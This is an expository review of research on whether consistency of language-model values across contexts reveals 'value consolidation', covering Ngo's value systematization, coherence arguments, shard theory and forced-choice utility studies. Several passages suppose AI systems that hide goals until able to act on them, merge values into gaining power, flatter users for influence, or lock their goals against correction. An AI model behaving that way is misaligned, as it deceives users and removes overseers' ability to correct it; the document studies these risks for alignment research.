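# Consistency of AI values across contexts as a sign of consolidation

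## What value consolidation is and why consistency might reveal it

Value consolidation is a hypothesised process in which a few broad values come to govern an AI system's many narrow values, each tied to particular situations. Researchers can't observe this process directly, so they check whether a language model's values agree across situations. Suppose a user asks a model outright whether honesty or kindness matters more when a friend has written a bad novel, and the model picks honesty. A company then deploys the same model as a counsellor, and when a client describes the same situation, the model picks kindness. Forty messages into a conversation about the client's life, the model's answer changes from one attempt to the next.

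The case is invented, but its parts resemble behaviour that researchers have measured. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI short scenes in which a speaker has to comment on someone's cake, poem or presentation. Each scene stated the speaker's real opinion, from one star to five, and the model picked one of eight remarks. The researchers then fitted a standard model of polite speech to the picks. It mainly assumes that a speaker scores each remark as φ × (how well it informs) + (1 − φ) × (how good it makes the listener feel). The fitted φ describes the balance that the choice of words projects, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. By default, the models leaned towards information. When told to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback,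 all three families swung sharply towards kindness. People also shift, but less. In the human data, φ fell from 0.49 when the aim was to inform to 0.37 when the aim was to be kind.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to answer more warmly, which is closer to a counsellor's role than an order to make someone feel good. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm model and its original reached 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, against 6.8 without any such context. Warm system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. A role on its own may even have the opposite effect. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 275 personas and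 found that the more agreeable ones were more sycophantic (readier to side with the user whatever the truth), but that models were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one. So the counsellor in the example could be franker than the default model.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) followed three open-weight models through long simulated conversations, of up to 15 turns, and used the models' internal activations to measure how far each had moved from its default character. Coding and writing help kept the models close to that character, while therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI moved them away from it. This measures values only indirectly, through character. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked values directly and found that a strong lean in the first reply faded over later turns, even when nobody was steering the model. None of these studies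 put one model through the whole sequence of direct question, role and long conversation.

### Values, contexts and personas

A value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others, which an observer infers from what a model says or does. This definition makes no claim about feelings. It is also weaker than Richard Ngo's in *Value systematization* (2023), an essay on how AI values might become coherent. Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable for their own sake. Behaviour seldom shows whether a model is honest for honesty's sake or because honesty earns approval, and Ngo doubts that these two kinds of motive can be clearly separated.

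Context is everything in the input that surrounds a choice: the wording, the language, the character the model is playing, the earlier conversation and the task setting. A framing is a narrower change, of wording or viewpoint, that leaves the choice the same. Murthy and colleagues wrote their scenes in the first, second and third person but kept the cake and its star rating the same. If a scene had added that the baker lost her job that morning, the choice would have been different, and a gentler answer would not have been inconsistent. An experimenter who treats that kind of change as a framing will mistake good judgement for incoherence.

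A persona is the character a model speaks as. One model can speak as many characters because of how it is trained. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. To predict what a character in a story or a poster on a forum will write next, it helps to model what that person believes and wants, so the network learns to represent many characters. Later training, called post-training, adjusts the network on dialogues until one character, the Assistant, answers as the developer would like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training refines this one character but leaves the basic setup in place. A system prompt, a piece of fiction or a distressed user can still bring out a different character. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default.

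This makes it unclear whose values would consolidate. On the account that Marks and colleagues favour, the Assistant's values might unify while the other characters in the same network kept their own. They also describe a rival account in which the network has aims of its own, separate from its characters, and plays the Assistant only as a means to those aims. If that were right, consistency among the Assistant's answers would reveal little about the values that matter most. They are unsure how complete their favoured account is, so it is also uncertain how much a consistency test can show.

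### The worry

In the example of the bad novel, consolidation would mean that one consideration, perhaps the writer's long-term good, came to determine what the model says as the Assistant, as the counsellor and at message forty. Ngo calls a closely related process value systematization. He expects a model guided by many local habits, such as obedience, honesty and curiosity, to behave acceptably most of the time, because an extreme act would conflict with several of them at once. The same model guided by one broad value, such as gaining influence over people, would not be restrained in this way, and would be honest only while honesty was useful. Nate Soares described another source of the worry in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not.

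Ngo thinks systematization would be hard to predict or detect. Consistency is an appealing signal because researchers can measure it now, by asking ordinary questions of models that have done no harm. If a few values are replacing many, a model's choices should become more consistent across settings, possibly before it meets a situation where the change in its values is dangerous. How good a signal this is depends heavily on what "consistent" means.

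### Five meanings of consistency

Researchers use the word for at least five properties:

- Internal coherence is agreement among a model's choices within one context. Example: a model that picks honesty over kindness, and kindness over brevity, also picks honesty over brevity.
- Cross-context agreement is similarity of the same preferences when researchers measure them in different contexts. Example: the model puts honesty above kindness both as the Assistant and as the counsellor.
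- Few values explaining many choices means that a short list of values predicts most of what the model picks. Example: from the weight it gives to users' long-term good, an observer can predict when it will be blunt, when gentle, and when it will refuse.
- Wide scope means that a value applies across a large range of situations and outcomes. Example: the model applies honesty to feedback on a novel, to a negotiation between two firms and to reports about its own mistakes.
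- A link from stated preference to action means that the model does what its answers would lead one to expect. Example: having said that honesty comes first, it reports the failed test in its own code.

A model's preferences can be coherent within each persona and still differ between personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose between pairs of tasks as the Assistant and as other personas, including an evil one. For each persona they fitted a utility model, which gives each task a score and predicts choices from the differences between scores. The evil persona's scores had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146), so the Assistant's preferences were almost useless for predicting the evil persona's. The correlation could be this low even if each persona ranked its tasks without contradiction.

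Evidence in the wider literature is similarly mixed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gathers evidence that larger models have more internally consistent preferences, but also that personas still drift over long dialogues and long stretches of autonomous work. A reader who saw only the evidence on preferences might conclude that models are settling down, while one who saw only the evidence on drift might conclude the opposite.

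Published measures tend to cover part of the list. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines value consistency as similarity across four things: paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, open-ended and multiple-choice formats, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. It presents these four measures as a starting point and invites others. The four mostly measure agreement across contexts. A model could score perfectly on all of them even if its opinions on different topics were unconnected and it never acted on any of them.

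The recent claim that comes closest to consolidation has the same gap. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores models on ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme and projects the results onto a map. Results from earlier and smaller Qwen models scatter widely, while those from later and larger ones form tight clusters. The paper calls this trend "value crystallization". A tight cluster suggests that a model's value profile has become steady, but a steady profile can still spread its weight over all ten values, without any value having been absorbed into another. The projection method, UMAP, also distorts distances, so the map is only a rough guide to how tightly the scores cluster.

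The scope of a preference and whether a model acts on it need separate tests. A model that always writes dates with the year first has a stable preference, but it isn't of interest here because it affects only dates. The models that Murthy and colleagues studied answered multiple-choice questions, which doesn't show whether they would tell an actual baker that the cake was bad.

### Why no single score measures consolidation

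If a model's values were consolidating, several of these properties should change together. Its choices would agree across contexts, fewer values would be enough to predict them, those values would affect choices that used to depend on narrower ones, and the model would act on them. Internal coherence would probably rise too, since a single dominant value leaves less room for contradictions.

Each change, taken alone, has a simpler explanation than consolidation. Better reasoning could remove contradictions from a model's choices without changing what it favours. A model may behave consistently across contexts because its developer trained it to. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, for example, describes training that makes models behave the same across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. A short list of values will look sufficient if the questionnaire is narrow, because "avoid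 harm" explains nearly every answer to a set of questions about harm. A value may seem wide in scope because the model repeats it whenever asked, and training on one kind of task can make a model's actions match its stated values on that task only.

A low consistency score doesn't rule out consolidation either. Murthy and colleagues told their models to make someone feel good, and the models followed the instruction. Obedience alone could make a model frank under one instruction and gentle under another, so an apparent switch between honesty and kindness may be the result of a single value. Ngo's more worrying candidate, gaining influence over people, would also look inconsistent, since a model with that aim has reason to flatter one user and be frank with another. A test that measures only honesty and kindness would show inconsistency and miss the broader value. To detect that value, researchers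 would have to guess what it is and check whether it predicts the switches.

High scores don't show whether a model's values are good. Some developers want consistency. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, the company asks for values that keep them safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". *Incoherent Values?* (2026) goes further and treats coherent values as fundamental to alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Ngo is concerned about systematization, but writes that it "isn't necessarily bad" and lists benevolence towards other agents among its possible results. A model that had consolidated around benevolence and one that had consolidated around influence could score the same on all five properties, and their answers might also match until the two aims called for different actions.

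## What theory predicts about values becoming unified

Theorists disagree about whether AI values will consolidate. Some expect a few broad values to absorb the narrow ones as a system learns or reflects, while others expect values to stay tied to the situations in which training rewarded them. Few of these writers had a consistency test in mind, so we mostly have to infer what results each view implies.

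### Old values as special cases of new ones

Ngo's *Value systematization* gives the most direct account of how consolidation could happen. It defines the process as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler values with a wider scope. Ngo models this on how people revise beliefs, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Similarly, utilitarians start with moral intuitions like everyone else's but come to see many of them as special cases of maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for itself may conclude, after becoming a utilitarian, that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever a lie is useful.

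Such a revision trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarianism is very simple, but most people won't accept some of its conclusions. Extending concern from family and friends to strangers preserves far more of what a person already cared about. Neural networks are subject to both pressures. Training changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve what is already there, but networks also tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency because it helps models handle new tasks.

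A model's present values may do very little to determine which unified values it ends up with. In Ngo's examples, obedience and human morality might merge into the goal of doing what a person would have wanted under idealised conditions, which is presumably one of the outcomes he counts as helpful. Obedience and a wish to appear trustworthy might merge into the goal of getting high reward. Curiosity, which users often like, and a habit of stockpiling resources might merge into the goal of gaining power over the world.

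If this is how values develop, a model's values should become more consistent across contexts, but a test could easily miss the change. Systematization might leave most of the model's goals in place and change only which ones it pursues for their own sake. If a model stopped valuing honesty for its own sake and began valuing it as a means to another goal, it would answer ordinary questions about honesty just as it did before. If its new values were misaligned, it could keep behaving well until it was able to act on them.

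The change may also come late. Ngo suggests that novel inputs might trigger it, just as a politician who promises to govern well might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. A questionnaire full of familiar dilemmas could then show many narrow values until the model is deployed and those values unify. To test for this, researchers would have to put models in situations unlike their training and check whether their choices follow from some broader value or are merely odd.

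In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked why an agent would unify its values in this way. Suppose it values X, Y and Z, and notices that a simpler value W would generate all three. Its current values give it no reason to start caring about W. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to keep unchanged. Rules such as "don't lie" and "don't hurt people" give no answer when they conflict, and may not settle what counts as a lie. A broader value can resolve the conflict and clarify the rules, and he thinks highly capable systems will probably be able to notice and repair the parts of their thinking that make no sense. The reader wasn't persuaded, since some values are already clear. For example, someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute can keep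 wanting that after learning what the whole machine is for.

Another reader pointed out that an agent could settle each conflict with an exception ("in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y"), much as a chess expert's rules become finer and gain special cases. Exceptions also make choices more consistent, which makes it hard to detect consolidation from consistency. A model with enough exceptions would answer the question about the bad novel the same way every time, and its coherence score would look like that of a model with one master value. But the number of values needed to predict its choices would fall if its values had merged, and stay level or rise if it had only collected exceptions.

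Ngo calls the idea very speculative. He also expects AI systems to systematize less than people do. Human brains are much too small to avoid economising and learn from far less data, so they need simple values more than artificial networks do. Even people systematize unevenly, since they systematize their morals but rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food.

### When values narrow instead

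The opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization, makes an agent's values more specific. He imagines an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources and then goes through further training in which money is the only resource available. This training rewards "acquire money" as highly as "acquire resources". If the narrower value is simpler, the broader one may disappear.

This narrowing could look like stability in a consistency test. The model would choose as before within financial tasks, and only a test that offered it land or computing power would show that the value had shrunk. Measuring a value's scope therefore requires options well outside the model's most recent training.

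The two processes can also work together. If all but one of an agent's values merge into a single broad value, the remaining one becomes disproportionately complicated to keep, and concretization may discard it. If that value is a scruple about deceiving people, losing it would matter more than the merger. Ngo also sees reason for hope in the case of a model that behaves well only to reach a hidden goal. Such a model has to maintain a goal that rarely affects what it does, so training might simplify the model by removing that goal and making it care about good behaviour directly.

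### Money pumps and the pressure towards coherence

A different argument for consolidation starts from a way of losing money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to none. Suppose this person holds an apple and will pay a cent for any exchange they like:

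1. They pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
2. They pay a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
3. They pay a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

They now hold the apple they began with but are three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the same trades, which is called a money pump. No set of scores could describe such preferences, because the apple would need a higher score than the pear, the pear a higher score than the quince, and the quince a higher score than the apple.

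Coherence arguments generalise this point. An agent that avoids all predictable losses of this kind must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. That means giving every outcome *o* a value *U(o)* and taking the action *a* with the largest sum of *P(o | a) × U(o)* over all possible outcomes, where *P(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome given the action. Some people have concluded from this that advanced AI will pursue goals single-mindedly, and therefore dangerously.

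Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches on the ground is coherent if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but they haven't been exploited, because they wanted the trip. Coherence doesn't limit what an agent may want, so coherence alone doesn't imply that the agent has a goal in the everyday sense.

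Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but thinks it misses the point. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. It also depends on what happens inside the agent, not only on what an observer sees. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. Someone defending the assistant could invent a preference that fits these choices. But if the assistant just wants its user to have both a gym and money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

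Grace describes three ways the pressure towards coherence could act. Agents might reform themselves, the people or selection processes that produce them might favour coherent ones, or coherent agents might outcompete others. She guesses that reform would leave an agent much the same but less conflicted. For example, an agent that was indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It would also push harder in the direction it was already going, just as a company gets more done when it stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans.

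Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, yet many still violate expected utility when choosing between the gambles in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. It has to be able to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough to care, respond to the possible loss by wanting to be coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. A chatbot answering a questionnaire hardly meets these conditions, since it loses nothing when a researcher finds a cycle in its preferences and it can't rewrite its own weights. For current models, then, most of the pressure would have to come from developers and competition, and preference cycles should disappear first where they cause someone a loss.

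Grace notes in an aside that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is not incoherent. Its preferences depend on the day, and it has no obvious internal pressure to change them. Similarly, a model that prefers kindness as a counsellor and honesty as the default Assistant may have no incoherence to fix. Coherence arguments therefore predict greater internal coherence, but they predict little about the agreement that tests measure when they compare contexts. The exception is when the difference works against the interests of the model's owner. An owner who would not trade thirteen blue balls for a red one will want to fix an assistant that trades fifteen on Tuesdays.

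### Values that stay tied to situations

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory treats context as part of what a value is. When training rewards a behaviour, it strengthens whatever in the network produced that behaviour in that kind of situation. Over time the network acquires many "shards", which are influences on its decisions that become active in particular circumstances. A model might have one shard that favours reassurance when a user sounds upset and another that favours precision when the conversation includes code. If an upset user pastes in broken code, both shards are active, and the reply depends on their relative strength.

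Some alignment researchers doubt that intelligent systems naturally end up with a single fixed utility function. Their main evidence is that evolution selected animals for reproductive success, yet mammals came to want play, friendship and safety for their own sake, and to want them more or less depending on the circumstances. A creature with values like these would also be reluctant to unify them. Few people, for example, would take a pill that made them maximise one simple function, because they would lose much of what they care about.

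The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks, though, because no animal could inspect its own motives in detail and rewrite them, while a capable AI system might be able to. A system with scattered values could also build a more unified successor without changing itself. And coherence comes in degrees, so even if perfect coherence is unnatural, a dangerous degree of it may not be.

Ngo is sympathetic to thinking in terms of shards but sceptical of using them to argue that AI risk is very unlikely. Shards that negotiate may form coalitions, and a coalition can leave some of its members with almost no power. For example, a model's old concern for honesty might survive as a shard but no longer determine what the model does.

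If values stay contextual, a model's choices should be fairly consistent within each kind of situation but differ between kinds, and those differences should not shrink much as models grow more capable. The differences should also be predictable from features of the situation, such as whether the user is upset or the task involves code. A model whose choice changed between attempts at the same input would give shard theory little support, because nothing in the situation would explain the change.

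### Weighted and if-else compromises

Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could hold two goals when neither replaces the other. He wrote it as background to AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, and it concerns Agent-3, an imagined system that does the work of human research engineers. In a weighted compromise, the system cares about both goals everywhere and trades them off at some rate. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when a certain condition holds and the other when it doesn't.

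The φ that Murthy and colleagues fitted to polite speech is a weight that sets the balance between informing people and pleasing them. If a model's values were a weighted compromise between the two, φ would be about the same in every context. If they were an if-else compromise, φ would jump whenever the condition changed, for instance when the conversation turned to someone's feelings.

Weighted and if-else compromises also differ in whether a model takes easy opportunities to serve one value while pursuing another, and this subtler difference suggests a better test. Kokotajlo describes a person who adopts their employer's aims at work and their activist group's aims among activists. At work, they don't notice that their employer could help the cause at almost no cost, and among the activists, it doesn't occur to them to ask for useful feedback on the company's advertising. Someone who weighed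 both aims everywhere would take these opportunities. Researchers could therefore give a model a task that engages one value and, partway through, offer it a way to serve another with almost no loss to the first. A model with a weighted compromise should usually accept, while one with an if-else compromise should ignore the offer.

Researchers have found an if-else goal in a very small network. In an experiment that Kokotajlo recounts, they trained the network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right area. The network learned roughly to head for the top-right corner and, once there, to go to the cheese. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it. This goal and the intended one ("get the cheese") had produced equally good behaviour during training, so consistent behaviour in the training mazes could not have shown which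 goal the network had.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of compromise was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. They gave 80%, 90% and 80% for if-else compromises. For weighted compromises, Kokotajlo gave 40% and his colleagues gave 90% and 80%. The two kinds can occur together, so the figures needn't add up to 100%. All three say they are extremely uncertain, but none of them expected a system that capable to be free of situation-dependent goals.

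They also think goals may hold steady only within a normal range of situations. Friends who profess the same values can disagree about trolley problems and infinite populations in their first philosophy class, and a student's answer may depend on which film they saw the night before. Similarly, an AI system might follow consistent goals in situations like those of its training and act unpredictably, though still competently, in very different ones. Agreement across contexts would then be high on everyday questions and fall as the questions became stranger. One would expect the opposite if novelty triggered systematization and the new value was already in control.

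### Models that reason about their goals

A model might also unify its values by reasoning about them. Developers train models on long tasks, which require a lot of reasoning about goals. The model has to work out what a subgoal is for, whether it still makes sense, and what the user meant. These questions aren't sharply separate from the question of why it follows the user's instructions at all. The answer to that question isn't obvious, because a model's most basic goals exist only as tendencies in its weights, and neither the model nor its developers can read them directly.

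Once a model considers the question, its reasoning may lead to conclusions unlike anything in its training. It might consider how one of its principles would apply if it were in charge of everything, which people seldom need to think about. Its conclusions could persist if it has memory that lasts across tasks. It may then notice that several open-ended goals compete for its time, rank them, and try to keep its future self from changing the ranking. This would make its values, which had been easy to redirect, hard to correct.

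One objection is that reasoning about a drive doesn't remove it. People who question whether they want to feel thirst still get thirsty. Developers have put enormous effort into making models follow instructions, and a model that stopped to reflect on its goals during a task would have lost reward. But hunger strikers override a basic drive for a goal they reached by reasoning. Training also stops discouraging such reflection once it stops appearing, so the discouragement may be barely strong enough for the situations that came up in training. Even if a model does reflect on its goals, the outcome could be benign. It might decide that it has no goals beyond the task in hand, or that it wants to protect the values its developers gave it.

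Researchers could test this by measuring a model's preferences, having it reason at length about its goals, and then measuring its preferences again. The preferences should become more consistent across contexts, perhaps abruptly, and stay that way if the model can remember its conclusions. Separate copies might settle on different goals, depending on how each one's reasoning went. Each copy would then become more consistent with itself but less like the others, and a study that averaged over the copies could report that coherence had gone down.

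### A warning sign or a condition of trust

If a test found that a model's values were becoming coherent, this would be a reason for concern on Ngo's account. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that preferences grow more coherent as models get larger, and the subtitle of their paper includes the phrase "controlling emergent value systems".

Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar dispute that finding in *Incoherent Values?* and want coherence to increase. They argue that trusting another agent requires its values to be both reasonable, meaning within the range a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent, meaning that its choice in one situation helps predict its choice in a related one. An agent could choose reasonably every time anyone checked and still be impossible to rely on if its choices were unconnected. They think coherence is probably necessary for AI agents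 to act safely outside their training conditions, and hope their measurements will eventually serve as a reward signal for producing it.

Much of this conflict comes from using one word for two things. Ajayi and her colleagues want choices that extend predictably from one case to the next, while Ngo fears a reduction in the number of values. A model could make predictable choices and still keep many separate values, provided each was steady.

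Researchers still disagree about what protects people in an unfamiliar situation. Ngo relies on a model's many local values holding each other in check, while Ajayi and her colleagues rely on good values carrying over from familiar cases. Which protection is better depends on how likely it is that training has instilled the right values. If it probably has, coherence makes them dependable. If it has instilled a mixture of good and bad values, greater coherence risks letting the bad ones prevail, and Grace's point about waste suggests that the model will act more forcefully on whichever values prevail than it did on the mixture.

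### Training towards coherence

Developers have already begun to make that choice. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that training increasingly pushes models towards coherence. Some training rewards a model for admitting uncertainty instead of guessing, which gives it a more accurate sense of its own reliability. Other training targets self-consistency directly, or builds a particular character and then stabilises it. Longer tasks add to the pressure because a model meets more setbacks and needs a steady way of deciding whether to persist, change its approach, ask for help or give up. Working alongside other AI agents also adds to it, because those agents can only plan around a model that behaves predictably.

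The paper's most direct evidence that training has such effects comes from OLMo-2-32B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The version with only pretraining already had an internal signal of how positive or negative things are, but that signal had almost no influence on the model's choices. The influence appeared during a later stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. This result covers only one model and one kind of signal, not a whole system of values, but it is an example of training linking an existing representation to choices, which is the kind of change consolidation would need.

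Consistency training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones, according to 2026 work by David Africa and a co-author, cited in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. It also makes the other theories harder to test, since it could raise coherence without any spontaneous process like systematization. Comparing a model before and after such training would help to separate the training's effect from that of a spontaneous process. So would testing topics and personas that the training didn't cover, where the effect of training alone should be weaker.

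| Account | Choices within one context | Choices across contexts | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value systematization | Contradictions become rarer | Agreement rises, perhaps only after novel situations | Fewer values predict more choices, including choices that narrower values used to govern |
| Value concretization | Little change | Agreement holds near the latest training and falls elsewhere | A value stops affecting outcomes it used to cover |
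| Coherence pressure | Preference cycles become rarer | No clear change unless differences cost developers or users something | Cycles disappear first where they are expensive |
| Contextual values (shard theory) | Fairly coherent within each kind of situation | Differences persist as capability grows | Features of the situation predict the differences |
| Weighted compromise | Coherent | The same rate of trade-off everywhere | The model takes cheap chances to serve its other goal |
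| If-else compromise | Coherent while the condition stays the same | An abrupt switch when the condition changes | The model passes up cheap chances to serve its other goal |
| Reflection on goals | Coherence rises after long reasoning about goals | Agreement rises within one copy, while copies may diverge | The change lasts if the model has memory |
| Training for consistency | Coherence rises with the amount of such training | Agreement rises mainly where developers trained for it | Weaker effects on untrained topics and personas |

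## Forced-choice tests of internal coherence

If something is pushing language models towards coherence, contradictions among their choices should become rarer. Researchers test for this by making a model choose between two options, over thousands of pairs. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that preferences become more coherent as models grow more capable. In June 2026, *Incoherent Values?* reported significant incoherence in even the most capable models it tested, and no sign that capability removes it.

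### How picks become scores

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes. Some happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others to the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave the model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and asked it to answer with a single letter which implied state of the world it would prefer. They report results for 23 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, although an appendix lists 33.

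For each model, the procedure had four steps:

1. Choose the pairs. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about 8,965 of them. After a random start, they favoured pairs whose scores were close so far and whose outcomes had seldom come up.
2. Ask about each pair 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first. If the model picks the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, its preference for the kayak is 75%.
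3. Fit a utility model that gives every outcome a score.
4. Test the scores on randomly chosen pairs that the fit did not use.

The utility model is Thurstonian, which means that each outcome has a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean μ and a spread σ, instead of one fixed score. It predicts how often the language model will pick outcome *x* over outcome *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

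Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose the fit gives the kayak a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.6, and gives the fall in poverty a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and √(0.36 + 0.64) is also 1, so the language model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. If a horse has a mean of −0.3 and a spread of 0.8, the formula predicts that the language model will choose the fall in poverty over the horse 91% of the time, even if it was never asked to compare the two. If it usually picks the horse, the fit is wrong about that pair.

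The cycle test takes three outcomes at random and checks whether the preferences among them run in a circle, like those of the person who kept paying to swap fruit. It doesn't require the scores. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns for three pairs are circular.

### Fewer cycles and a better fit

Cycles became much rarer as capability rose, and fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The utility model's accuracy on held-out pairs also rose with MMLU accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 across models.

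Mazeika and colleagues added a comparison with random choice in the version they presented at NeurIPS later that year. Scores fitted to coin flips correctly predicted 50.3% of the choices in pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 92.0% for scores fitted to GPT-4o's choices. They also report the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle rate as −1.61, without stating the base. If the base is 10, the rate is about 2.5%, so GPT-4o would not be among the models below 1%.

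A rough sense of good and bad is enough to come close to GPT-4o's results. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into five grades of equal size, from terrible to wonderful, always picks the outcome with the better grade, and flips a coin when the grades are the same. Three random outcomes share a grade 4% of the time, and a quarter of those triples form a cycle, so the cycle rate would be 1%. Two random outcomes share a grade 20% of the time, and the fit would get about half of those pairs wrong, so it would be about 90% accurate overall.

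A good fit also doesn't show how many values a language model has. The utility model has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a spread for each of the 500 outcomes, so it would fit equally well whether the language model based all its choices on one broad value or had a separate preference for each outcome. The rise in fit is evidence of internal coherence, but further evidence would be needed to show consolidation.

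Another of the study's tests used gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If a model maximises expected utility, its score for a gamble should equal the average score of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models (a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU). The gap also shrank with capability when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as in a question about an upcoming election.

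Another test measured whether models value some things as means to others, which matters because systematization could turn a value such as honesty into a mere means. The researchers wrote 20 two-step scenarios. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it, or doesn't, with a 20% chance. In more capable models, the scores for working hard and not working hard were closer to what their likely results would justify. The match was much worse when the researchers swapped in unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely. This suggests the models weren't just scoring "works hard" as a pleasant phrase, though 20 scenarios this simple are limited evidence about a whole system of values.

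The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and compared each answer with the scores from forced choices. The largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time, which is far above chance with so many paintings to choose from. Fame could explain some of the agreement, since models readily name famous paintings and also choose them in head-to-head comparisons. The answers also provide only limited evidence of how a model would act.

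Models' internal activations also provide some evidence. The researchers trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's score from these activations. The predictors did little better than chance on a Llama model with one billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they did almost as well as scores fitted directly to the choices. So larger models seem to represent something like the score while processing the outcome, and a predictor can estimate it without the model having to make a choice.

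### What the models preferred

The scores can also be used to calculate exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve in which the score grows with the logarithm of the number. By this calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. They note that the same model, when asked outright, may answer that it does not rank countries' populations. A model's choices can thus be coherent within one kind of question and still conflict with its answers to another.

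Greater coherence did not come with a stronger preference for power. The researchers labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, and found that more capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, although a few models with high MMLU scores still strongly preferred it. Preferences for other kinds of power showed no clear trend. A separate test of whether models accept changes to their values gave a less reassuring result.

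Larger models' preferences were also more alike, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If they are right, some of the coherence within each model may have the same cause, since a network that has learned how people usually rank outcomes will reproduce a fairly orderly ranking. They also warn that comparisons between models are imperfect because the prompt doesn't specify background facts. For example, a model might give a cure for cancer a low score because it assumes cancer is already curable.

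Developers can change the ranking directly. The researchers used a larger model to simulate a panel of six American citizens for each question, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the panels' answers. On new questions, its agreement with the panel majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### What averaging over order can hide

Asking each question in both orders is meant to cancel any bias towards answering A or B. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. They conclude that GPT-4o answers A when it is indifferent, since the prompt gives it no other way to express a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B when indifferent. Averaging the two orders converts either pattern into a 50% preference, and the averaged data fit a utility model much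 better than the raw data do.

The better fit doesn't show that the habit expresses indifference, because averaging cancels a fixed lean towards one letter whatever its cause. Averaging can also turn a disagreement between the two orders into a preference. Suppose a model picks the car ten times out of ten when the car comes first, but only four times out of ten when it comes second. The study would average these and record a 70% preference for the car, although the model usually takes the money when the car comes second.

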